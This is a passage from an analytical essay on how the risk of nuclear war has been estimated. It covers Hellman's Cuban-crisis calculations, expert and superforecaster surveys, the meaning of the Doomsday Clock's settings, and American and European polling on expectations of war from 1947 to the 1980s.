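The highest result is 200 times the lowest. If the annual risk stayed constant for forty years, the chance of nuclear use over that period would range from about 0.4 percent to about 55 percent. Most of that spread comes from the column, which reflects the same disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy that the calculation was meant to get past.

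Hellman set aside Bundy's and Dillon's optimism because they had not known about the torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. But Kennedy hadn't known about them either, so this is a reason to raise every participant's figure, though by an unknown amount. Historians also disagree about whether a torpedo was nearly launched. Baum and colleagues cite one account in which a submarine captain ordered his crew to ready the weapon and a fellow officer stopped the launch, and another in which the submarine never came close to firing.

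He called his result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, Korea and every other place where a war might start. But he chose Cuba because a crisis had happened there, which guaranteed a count above zero and biased the result upward. The omitted places probably matter more, but the method can't guarantee a lower bound when its least certain input is a judgement.

By 2021 Hellman had simplified the argument further and was estimating the risk only to the nearest power of ten. He thought 10 percent a year was too high, because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He thought 0.1 percent was too low, because it would mean the world could probably continue its present policies for about a thousand years without a nuclear war. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises, and he thought at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That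 left 1 percent a year, by which he meant anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

This argument also depends on how dangerous a crisis is. If each crisis has a one-in-three chance of turning nuclear, nuclear war is almost certain over 15 crises. At Bundy's figure of one in 100, the chance is only 14 percent, and 0.1 percent a year no longer looks too low.

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) raised his estimate after Russia invaded Ukraine. He compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, those risks are about 1 percent and about 17 percent a year.

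### Counting every path to war

Baum and colleagues set out to model all the ways a nuclear war could begin. Their model resembles a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They divide nuclear wars into those in which a state intends to strike first and those in which it wrongly believes it is retaliating. Within each branch, they separate wars that grow out of a conventional war, a crisis or a non-war nuclear explosion such as a terrorist attack, and they distinguish several kinds of false alarm, which gives 14 scenarios in all. An analyst who could estimate a rate for each scenario could combine them into an overall rate of nuclear war.

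Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of nuclear war, because they decided that any figure would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. They compiled 60 historical incidents to supply the rates such an estimate needs, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945, but a list of incidents doesn't show how close each came to war. Specialists who have studied the same cases disagree completely. Some conclude that many came quite close, while one concludes that none has since 1945. Hellman had the same problem with a single crisis and used a range of probabilities.

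Analysts who do fill in the numbers can get very wide ranges. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a wiki page that collects such results, lists an annual risk of 0.0001 to 7 percent from a 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues. The page is a weak source for the exact figures. It also notes that the risk cannot have been 7 percent a year for the past 70 years, since a war would almost certainly have happened by now.

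Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. The best substitute is to study close calls. Bennett, a political scientist, argues that a fuller list of them can help set a lower bound on the risk, though not a precise estimate. Even the lower bound depends on judging what would have happened if an officer or a president had decided differently.

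In *Reflections*, Scouras considers historical cases necessary because they reveal paths to war that nobody would have imagined, but experts still have to judge which of them could recur. Probabilistic risk assessment has worked well for power plants and the space shuttle, but it is much less mature where people adapt to one another and no analyst can list their choices in advance. He still values the exercise of defining each outcome and tracing the steps that lead to it, even if nobody attaches numbers to the steps. He also finds useful general principles in complex systems theory, which studies how large systems fail in ways that their parts do not reveal, but apparently no one has built the detailed model of deterrence that it would need.

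Scouras considers even a very wide range useful. If careful experts cannot rule out either a high or a low probability, their uncertainty undermines the common belief that the risk is safely low.

He is more doubtful about projecting an annual risk far ahead. The formula that turns a small annual risk into near-certainty over centuries assumes that the risk never declines, which he considers improbable. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of its value every year, the chance that war ever happens is only about 10 percent. In 1989 Avenhaus and colleagues had already published a model in which the probability declines each year.

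### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Researchers have also asked groups of specialists for an overall percentage. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the main earlier surveys and reports the largest one so far. Both the 2022 and 2024 surveys included superforecasters, people who have outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. The table's last column converts each median (the middle answer) into a constant annual risk.

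| Year | Who answered | Event | Period | Median | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1997 | 23 non-experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 50 years | 30% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack anywhere | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% | To 2050 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
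| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% | To 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The events differ too much for the medians to form a trend. The 2005 question, from a survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, covered a single bomb set off by terrorists, a prominent fear in the years after September 2001. William Perry, a former defence secretary, had given even odds of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade, while the physicist David Albright put the chance below 1 percent.

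Scouras criticises the Lugar survey's report for highlighting the average answer of 29 percent when individual answers ran from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The answers differed so widely that most of the experts must have been wrong. Scouras also objects that the survey recorded no reasons and that each expert had to assess the whole problem, although hardly anyone is an expert on terrorists, Pakistani command systems and Russian strategy at once. The answers also show an odd peak between 50 and 59 percent. Scouras noticed that individual experts, too, tend to settle on either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that human intuition about such events is coarse.

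Williams and colleagues avoided some of these faults in a study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The main survey ran between March and May 2024. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked people to nominate colleagues they disagreed with as well as ones they agreed with. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 3,800 words of explanation, and the median superforecaster spent about 13 hours.

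The participants still disagreed. A quarter of the experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 percent or more. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. People who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates said that no one had used nuclear weapons since 1945, that most leaders are rational, and that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities.

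The superforecasters' record gives only limited reason to prefer their estimates, because most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. Neither group has a record on twenty-year questions about events that have never happened. To get an earlier check, the researchers asked everyone to predict the experts' median answer, which tests how well people understand expert opinion and only indirectly whether that opinion is right. The public figure also needs caution, because the institute originally recruited these respondents through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news.

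Scouras's main reservation about expert surveys applies here too. A good questionnaire can draw out what people know or can work out, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. He recommends splitting the problem into parts and giving each to the people who know it best. Williams and colleagues partly did this by asking about particular events before 2030. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25 percent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. But each participant still had to give an overall figure.

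The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* summarizes the article version of the 2024 survey. It gives the same medians and presents such forecasts as a complement to formal models and wargames. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and nuclear experts agree about nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

### Estimates and the policies they served

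Many of these figures came from people arguing for a cause. Snow wanted governments to restrict nuclear arms. Hellman called the level of risk unacceptable in his 2008 paper and attached the result to a signed public appeal. In 2021 he used his 1 percent estimate to side with one former defence secretary, McNamara, against another, James Schlesinger. McNamara had come to believe that relying on nuclear weapons indefinitely would destroy nations, while Schlesinger expected the United States to depend on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Waltz's near-zero probability supported Schlesinger's position.

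High estimates of the chance of nuclear war came from supporters of missile defence and pre-emptive attack as well as supporters of disarmament. Reagan argued in 1983 that missile defences would reduce the danger of nuclear war, and President George W. Bush later justified pre-emptive attack partly by arguing that deterrence might not stop hostile states and terrorists. Both arguments, like the case for abolishing nuclear weapons, assume that deterrence could well fail.

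A motive is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Hellman's high estimate may have come before his campaigning, as with the antinuclear activists in Fiske's review. He also published his inputs, so a supporter of deterrence can replace his 10 percent with Bundy's 1 percent and see how the result changes. Motive matters more for figures with no visible workings, such as Snow's certainty and Waltz's near-zero, because the reader has little else to judge them by.

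Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accuses some activists and scientists of "doom mongering". He says they exaggerate by describing nuclear war as a threat to human survival in order to make disarmament more persuasive. His complaint concerns the consequences of a war more than its probability. He took Hellman's work seriously and built on it. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, says that their conversations inspired the book, and that Hellman's call for serious studies led Congress to commission one from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

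People who agree on the probability of nuclear war can still want different policies. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a description of Kennedy's advisers in which the hawks backed whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the smallest risk of nuclear war, even if the missiles stayed. A hawk and a dove could both have accepted Bundy's estimate of one in 100. Scouras adds that deep cuts in arsenals might make a nuclear war less destructive but also more likely, if leaders came to fear it less. An estimate of today's risk isn't enough to decide whether to make those cuts, because the decision depends on how much they would change the risk.

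## What does the Doomsday Clock measure?

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known expert warning about nuclear war, and people often cite its settings as if they were estimates. It is a clock face on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The hands are set by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project. In January 2026 the Bulletin set them at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

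No formula converts the minutes into a probability. For example, the original drawing showed only the last 15 minutes before midnight, so one could try treating the share of those minutes already gone as the chance of catastrophe. That would give 53 percent for the first setting of seven minutes, 80 percent for the 1984 setting of three minutes, and 91 percent for today's setting, but an impossible minus 13 percent for the 1991 setting of 17 minutes.

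### Who sets the hands

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock in 1947 for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' first cover as a magazine. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye". She chose a clock to suggest urgency and bright orange to catch the eye, according to *The Many Movements Toward Oblivion Tracked By The Doomsday Clock* from To the Best of Our Knowledge. The first setting was therefore not based on how likely war was, and every later setting is a move from it.

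The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the minute hand in 1949, to three minutes to midnight. He consulted colleagues, but he alone was responsible for every move until he died in 1973, when the Bulletin's board of directors took over. The clock's return to three minutes in 1984 was therefore a group's judgement rather than one editor's. Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, reviews the setting every year. It consults a separate board of sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026.

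In Esquire Singapore's interview *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, a representative of the Bulletin said the experts must "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The representative also admitted that an expert on one danger may know very little about another. *The Doomsday Clock and Existential Risks*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls the decision "ultimately discretionary".

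A public hearing in Chicago in December 1995 showed how much discretion there is in setting the Clock. The Bulletin's 18 board members heard from a panel of 12, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Clock Is Still Ticking* (1996) reported some of the witnesses' proposed times. The pacifist editor Bradford Lyttle proposed midnight, because he thought governments should deactivate their nuclear weapons at once. Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer who feared that terrorists could build a weapon, said 11:58, but would have accepted 11:30 if plutonium were available only to governments. The political scientist John Mearsheimer said 10:00, because he thought nuclear weapons kept the peace between major powers. He also suggested a separate clock, set at about 11:45, for a war between countries such as India and Pakistan.

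These proposals span two hours, far more than the full range of the Clock's actual settings. The witnesses disagreed about the danger and had no shared idea of what a minute meant. The catastrophe that midnight stands for had not happened, so Lyttle's proposal of midnight was a demand for disarmament. The board settled on 11:46, three minutes closer to midnight than before.

### From three minutes to seventeen, and back to 85 seconds

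The table gives the settings that matter most here, with the Bulletin's main reasons.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpower restraint in regional conflicts; scientific cooperation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1981 | 4 minutes | Weapons designed for fighting a nuclear war; conflicts in Afghanistan, Poland and South Africa |
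| 1984 | 3 minutes | Faster arms race; breakdown of US-Soviet communication |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | INF Treaty |
| 1990 | 10 minutes | Fall of Soviet-backed governments in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and further unilateral cuts |
| 1995 | 14 minutes | Instability in Russia; poorly guarded nuclear material; stalled treaties |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; fears about Iran; climate change |
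| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear weapons; climate change; misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear weapons and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry; failing cooperation on nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks |

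At the start of 1984, the Bulletin's editors wrote of "extreme and immediate danger". Their editorial, later republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), described the clock's move from four minutes to three minutes before midnight as both a warning of where the arms race was leading and "a measure of the gravity of the current situation". It noted that the hand had been set closer to midnight only in response to the hydrogen bomb.

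The hand then moved back 14 minutes in under eight years. By 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both powers had agreed to deep cuts and taken most of their missiles and bombers off high alert. The directors argued vigorously over how far to move the hand and chose 17 minutes, which was outside the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn. The Bulletin's history says the change symbolised the "euphoria" many people felt at having survived 45 years without a nuclear exchange, which is different from a low estimate of future risk.

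In 2007 the board formally widened the Clock to cover climate change, the life sciences and other new technologies. Since then, a forward move has not necessarily meant that the board thinks nuclear war has become more likely. Earlier editors had also looked beyond nuclear weapons. In 1980 they complained of a drift toward disaster in "almost all realms of social activity", and in 1981 they listed the repression of human rights.

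*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists three conflicts involving nuclear powers and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cites record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria, synthetic organisms that might evade the natural controls on their growth. The board's concerns about AI were military use, disinformation and help with designing new pathogens. Because the clock covers all these dangers, a board member who thought the nuclear danger had stayed level in 2025 could still have voted to move the clock closer to midnight.

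### Level of danger, direction of policy or call to act?

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, where Rabinowitch had left it in 1960. If it measured the level of nuclear danger, the crisis would have been safer than every year since 2007. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020) contrasts Kennedy's high odds of war in 1962 with the Clock's 2020 setting of 100 seconds. That year the board claimed that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War".

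The Clock's defenders can fairly answer that a magazine could not react to a crisis that was over in days. Wargowski (2022), in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette*, finds that the Bulletin's first editorials about the crisis appeared in the issues from December 1962 to February 1963. But on Hellman's account, the danger of nuclear war comes largely from such crises, so an indicator that cannot respond to them misses the periods of greatest risk and could at best show how likely the next crisis is.

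The same thing happened in January 1995, when the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate. The Clock then stood at 17 minutes to midnight, the farthest it has ever been.

The dates fit better if the Clock shows how well governments are managing the danger. The hand has moved away from midnight eight times. Five of those moves followed arms agreements: the test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, the first strategic arms treaties in 1972, the INF Treaty in 1988 and START in 1991. Talks on a successor to START contributed to a sixth, in 2010. The clearest case is the 1963 move, which came a year after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Rabinowitch moved the hand back five minutes because the two governments had begun to cooperate. This was reasonable if the fright had made them more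 careful, but it was a judgement about the future rather than a record of what they had just risked.

Descriptions from people close to the Clock support this reading. Khalid, who attended one of the November meetings that decide the setting, writes in *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool* that the hand moves according to how well humanity is managing dangerous technologies. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) likewise explains the moves by whether anyone has acted against the threats, though it also says the Clock represents how much time humanity has left.

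The Bulletin has not consistently distinguished warning from forecasting. In 1949 its editors denied that they were telling Americans to expect atomic bombs within a month or a year. In 1953 they wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago, which sounds much like a forecast. The board has also described the probability of global catastrophe without giving a figure. It called that probability "very high" in the two years before the 2017 move, and in 2025 it said that every second of delay increased it.

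Public opinion did not follow the Clock either. Between 1980 and 1984 the hand went from seven minutes to midnight to three, while Western Europeans' average estimate of the chance of a world war fell by 17 points. The Clock's editors were watching weapons programmes and stalled negotiations, whereas Eurobarometer asked people about war itself, and an arms race can get worse without war seeming any closer.

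The Clock is also a call to act. The 2026 statement ends by recommending, among other things, that the United States and Russia resume arms talks and that Congress support renewable energy. In 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times, the board wanted to remind complacent officials in Washington and a tired public that the nuclear danger had not gone away. If complacency is a reason to move the hand forward, the setting depends partly on what the board thinks people need to hear. The eight backward moves are evidence that other considerations matter too, since a board that only wanted to raise alarm would be unlikely to have chosen 17 minutes to midnight.

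In *A Timely Prophet*, the political scientist Vuori (2010) analyses the resets using securitization, a theory from international relations which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival that calls for urgent measures. Vuori treats the resets as attempts to give an issue this status, or to remove it, on behalf of the whole world instead of a single state. He separates the scientists' arguments, which appealed to reason, from the symbol, which appealed to feelings. He doubts that an image could establish something as a security threat without words to fix its meaning, unless institutions already treated it as one.

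Vuori's distinction is useful because the Clock has two parts, a statement and the hands. The statement gives reasons that a reader can check, such as the expiry of a treaty. The hands add urgency and some dread, but no further information about likelihood. In that sense the Clock is an affective signal, not an affect-laden forecast, because the board doesn't state a likelihood. There is some reason to doubt that the signal changes anyone else's forecast, since *The Day After* was far more vivid and didn't change people's estimates.

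### The case against the Clock

The Clock is almost impossible to check as a forecast because midnight has no exact definition and the setting covers no stated period. A nuclear war would have a date, but climate change has no single moment at which it becomes a catastrophe. The editors set the Clock to three minutes to midnight in 1984, and the absence of nuclear war in the more than four decades since neither confirms their choice nor counts against it. By contrast, if a Western European in 1983 gave a 90 percent chance of world war by 1993, the absence of war by that date did count against the estimate.

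The size of a move has no fixed meaning either. Rabinowitch moved the hand four minutes after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In 2026 the board moved it four seconds. Another four-minute move would have carried it past midnight, and with so little room left, the Bulletin now counts in seconds. The board said in 2025 that even a one-second move should count as a sign of extreme danger, but readers have to learn this from the statement because the dial doesn't show it. A writer for Common Dreams thought that one second was far too small a move, given how deeply NATO had become involved in the war in Ukraine. After the invasion of Ukraine, Hellman raised his risk estimate about fifteenfold, while the board moved the hand only from 100 seconds to 90.

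Other critics object to the Clock's effect on its audience. Vaughan (2018), in *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, argues that the Clock undermines the Bulletin's mission of putting events into context. 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) expresses something closer to fatigue, as its author no longer felt a need for the reminder. Neither article measures how the Clock affects its readers.

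The Bulletin replies that the Clock is a symbol. In its mission text, which appears in Sam Heydt's *Bulletin of Atomic Energy Interview on Doomsday Clock* (2022), it calls the Clock "an educational tool" that helps the public quickly grasp the danger. The Bulletin's representative in the Esquire Singapore interview said the Clock works because it is simple and blunt, and gives people something to talk about where science might put them off. This is a good answer to the complaint that the Clock has no formula, since a warning sign doesn't need one. It is a weaker answer when the board ranks one year as more dangerous than another, because comparing levels of danger requires some common scale.

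Economists have nonetheless used the Clock's minutes to represent the threat of war when explaining how much people save. The settings for the early 1980s are good evidence that a group of well-informed scientists thought the superpowers were handling the danger worse each year, but not of the odds those scientists had in mind. Two directors could have agreed on three minutes in 1984 even if one put the chance of nuclear war that year at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent.

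## Did expectations follow events or news coverage?

Most people learned about the Cold War from the news, so a rise in the share who expected war could reflect a more dangerous world or more alarming headlines. In American polls from the 1940s to the 1980s, expectations of war mostly rose when the powers clashed and fell when tension eased. Heavy publicity about nuclear war without a new clash made people think about it more and worry somewhat more, but there is much less evidence that it made them think war was more likely.

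### Polls and front pages, 1947 to 1963

The most thorough evidence for the early Cold War comes from Mueller's regression analysis. He used 160 poll readings from 1947 to 1963 to estimate how much of the variation in the share of Americans who expected a world war went with variation in other factors. The share averaged 38 percent but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

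Before looking at world events, Mueller had to adjust for the time horizon in the poll question. On average, 15 percent of respondents expected war when pollsters asked about the next six months, 25 percent when they asked about two years, 39 percent for five years and 62 percent for ten. These differences alone account for 70 percent of the variance in the poll results. Without the adjustment, respondents would seem more fearful in a month when pollsters asked about ten years than in a month when they asked about two.

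Mueller measured tension using William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's scores of the New York Times front page for every day from January 1946 to December 1963. They classed the Western and Soviet behaviour reported in articles as belligerent or conciliatory, and gave more weight to articles with larger and more prominent headlines. This produced four scores a day, which Mueller added up over periods from ten days to a year before each poll.

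Once Mueller included these scores and some variables for the Korean War, the regression explained 90 percent of the variance, and its typical error fell from about 11 percentage points to about 7. War expectations were most firmly linked to belligerence by both sides over the two months before a poll. Western belligerence in the last ten days before the poll had an additional effect, but Soviet belligerence did not. He suggested that Americans found Western actions easier to interpret than Soviet ones. Belligerence more than four months old made little difference, except among the better educated.

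Conciliation changed expectations more slowly. Expectations of war fell when the Soviet Union had been conciliatory for several months. But when it had been conciliatory only in the ten days before a poll, slightly more people expected war, apparently because Americans distrusted sudden friendliness. Mueller could not find a separate effect of Western conciliation, which tended to occur in the same months as Western belligerence.

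During the Korean War, from June 1950 to March 1953, the share of Americans who expected a world war was about 14 percentage points higher than predicted from the front-page scores. The gap was still about 7 points in the last months before the armistice, and some of the effect lingered for years. This suggests that people were responding to more than the size of the headlines. But the scores covered only one newspaper's front page, and Americans also heard about the war from radio, newsreels and soldiers' letters.

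Mueller also tested whether a weak economy made people more likely to expect war. If a bad mood from any source raises forecasts, as in Johnson and Tversky's experiment with sad news stories, war expectations should have risen with unemployment. Neither the unemployment rate nor its change over the previous year had a strong enough effect to stay in the equation. People who expected a depression tended to expect a world war too, but hard times did not noticeably increase the number who expected war.

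The 90 percent figure probably overstates how well the model would fit new data, because Mueller chose it after examining scores of equations. He acknowledged that a period of one or four months would have worked almost as well as two. Many of the readings were also related, because pollsters often asked the same people about two time horizons and because one month's opinion resembles the last. This makes the results look more precise than they are. To compensate, he set a stricter standard of statistical significance for most of the variables he kept. The general pattern does not depend on the regression, since the raw readings also rise with the main crises.

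### Nine days in November 1950

In late November 1950, Chinese forces entered the Korean War while the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) was midway through a national survey. Mueller compared people interviewed before the news spread with those interviewed afterwards.

| Interview dates | Expected world war within two years | Expected world war within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 27 November | 37% | 73% |
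| 28 November to 2 December | 58% | 82% |

Within days, the share of Americans who expected war within two years rose by 21 points, and the share who expected it within ten years rose by 9. Among those who expected war within ten years, the proportion who expected it within two rose from about half before the news to about seven in ten afterwards. The news mainly led people to expect war sooner, partly because most Americans already expected one within the decade.

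Both groups answered the same questions, so a change in wording can't explain the jump. The order of the interviews was not random, and people who are hard to find at home may differ from others, but that is unlikely to account for a 21-point difference.

The poll shows how quickly forecasts could change after an event, though the rise could reflect dread as well as judgement, as in other crises.

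Expectations of war soon fell from their 1950 peaks but remained high for some time. In March 1951, 76 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years, according to Gallup polls reprinted in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003). By December 1952, with the Korean War still going on, the share was 54 percent. It reached a low of 19 percent in August 1959 and rose back to 53 percent in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

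### Separating the event from the headline

Gamson and Modigliani's scores combine what governments did with how prominently a newspaper reported it. The score goes up if Soviet troops move and the paper gives the story a large headline, but it also goes up if the paper gives a large headline to a minor threat. We would therefore expect the scores to match the polls closely whether people were following events or coverage.

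The scores also show clear signs of uneven coverage. On average, Western belligerence scored 50 percent higher than Soviet belligerence. Mueller doubted that the West was that much more belligerent, and thought newspapers paid closer attention to statements from the White House than to those from the Kremlin. He deliberately left the imbalance in the data because he wanted to measure what Americans were hearing at the time.

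Gamson and Modigliani compared the prominence of events in the newspaper with the importance experts later gave them, and found no great difference. This makes it less likely that the newspaper was inventing crises. But because coverage usually rose and fell with events, it is also harder to tell which one expectations followed. A better test would use a period when the news was full of nuclear war but the danger was receding, or when publicity increased without a new event.

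The end of the Cuban missile crisis is close to the first kind of case. Pollsters asked almost nobody nationally about the chance of war during the crisis, but NORC reinterviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November 1962. Smith reports that 65 percent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, compared with 28 percent that spring. Yet 45 percent said the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, and 28 percent said it had made war more likely.

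The two governments reached a settlement on 28 October, the second day of interviewing, so most respondents probably knew that the worst was over. Their answers are little evidence of what people expected at the height of the crisis, when Smith thinks fear of war probably peaked. But they show that most people could be thinking about nuclear war even as many of them believed it had become less likely.

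The national polls are consistent with this. In November 1962, 31 percent of the answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem concerned Cuba, more than in October, and the figure stayed above 20 percent until March. In April 1963 only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest share in the 1950s and 1960s, and 24 percent expected one within five years. Expectations of war had begun to fall before the missiles were found. The share who saw "much danger" of world war dropped from 49 percent in mid-1961, during the Berlin crisis, to 37 percent in June 1962.

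### From Afghanistan to the thaw

American attitudes to the Soviet Union changed sharply after 1979. Smith's *Red in the Morning* reports that the share of Americans who wanted more defence spending rose from 29 percent in 1978 to more than 60 percent in 1980, just after Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan and Iranians took American diplomats hostage. It fell by half over the next two years, the largest shift on any question in the first 14 years of NORC's General Social Survey. Dislike of the Soviet Union lasted longer. The share who gave it the lowest possible rating rose from about 23 percent in the mid-1970s to 45 percent in 1982, then fell to 27.5 percent by 1986.

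American forecasts of nuclear war may also have peaked in 1982. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged the answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991. On average, about 40 percent of respondents thought nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, compared with 22.5 percent in 1991. If both series are right, Americans disliked the Soviet Union most when they thought war most likely. Dislike may have raised their forecasts, or the same events may have affected both.

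However, Powell's averages are too rough to date the peak. They combine questions about "the next few years" with questions about whether nuclear war was inevitable at any time. In Mueller's data, the average share expecting war was about 37 percentage points higher when the question covered ten years than when it covered two, so a yearly average can change just because pollsters asked about different periods. The lowest average, 12.5 percent in 1986, comes from a single survey with two questions, one of them about nuclear war with China. The small decline between 1982 and 1983 could easily be due to differences in the questions asked.

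Answers to a repeated question are a better guide to the general direction of expectations. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, the share of Americans who thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent by 1989. The drop fits Mueller's finding that several months of conciliation lower expectations of war, but two survey results six years apart can't show which events mattered.

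Each year Gallup asked whether the coming year would be peaceful, troubled "with much international discord", or the same as the last. The share who expected a troubled year rose from 32 percent in November 1982 to 55 percent in a survey conducted from 11 November to 4 December 1983. It was back to 34 percent by late 1984 and had fallen to 19 percent by 1988. The 1983 survey followed the destruction of the Korean airliner and coincided with the arrival of the American missiles. It also came soon after the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and the American invasion of Grenada. The question covers any serious international dispute, so it measures expectations of trouble in general.

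A later reading from the same series shows how easily such a question can mislead. In 1986 the share expecting a troubled year rose from 31 to 56 percent, but the share expecting a peaceful year also rose, from 13 to 23 percent. The share answering "the same" fell from 51 to 16 percent, then returned to 49 percent in 1987. Opinion is unlikely to have moved in both directions at once and then back. Interviewers may have offered the middle answer less clearly in 1986.

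Answers to the "most important problem" question moved differently from the forecasts. Powell found that in a survey dated 8 December 1983, 18 percent named a concern related to nuclear war, twice the average for that year, while 52 percent named the economy. Economic concerns came first in every year from 1982 to 1994. Nuclear concerns came close only in 1985, and by then Western Europeans' average estimate of the chance of a world war had fallen to 23 percent, barely half its 1980 level. This suggests that forecasts didn't simply follow how much nuclear war was on people's minds.

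The question also tends to miss long-term dangers. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that few Americans mentioned global warming or the environment in reply to the usual wording. But these were the most common answers when other respondents were asked to name the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody did anything to stop it. The usual wording may have missed concern about nuclear war in the same way, so the 82 percent who named something else in December 1983 may still have been worried about it.

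### *The Day After*

Nuclear war also received publicity without a new event behind it when ABC broadcast the film *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Of all households with a television, 46 percent tuned in (the film's rating), as did 62 percent of those with a set switched on at the time (its share).

Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had introduced the public to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and freeze much of the Earth. He described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with 80 million readers, and his team hired a public relations firm to publicize it. Within a month, a large part of the country had seen or read a detailed account of life after a nuclear war.

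Fiske concluded from dozens of studies that the film had essentially no effect on forecasts, views about arms control or trust in leaders' handling of war and peace. Forecasts should have risen if vivid images make an event seem more likely, and she cites earlier research suggesting that imagining an event can have this effect.

The clearest effect was that people thought more about nuclear war. The increase appeared both in people who had watched the film and in those who had not, and it faded after several weeks. People also thought about the issue more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. One group of researchers therefore attributed the increase to the general commotion around the film rather than the film itself.

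People also grew more pessimistic about food, shelters, medical care and their own chances of survival in a nuclear war. Both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless and had less desire to survive one. Some viewers, especially the less educated, worried more, and the emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. However, some researchers found no change in some of the feelings they measured.

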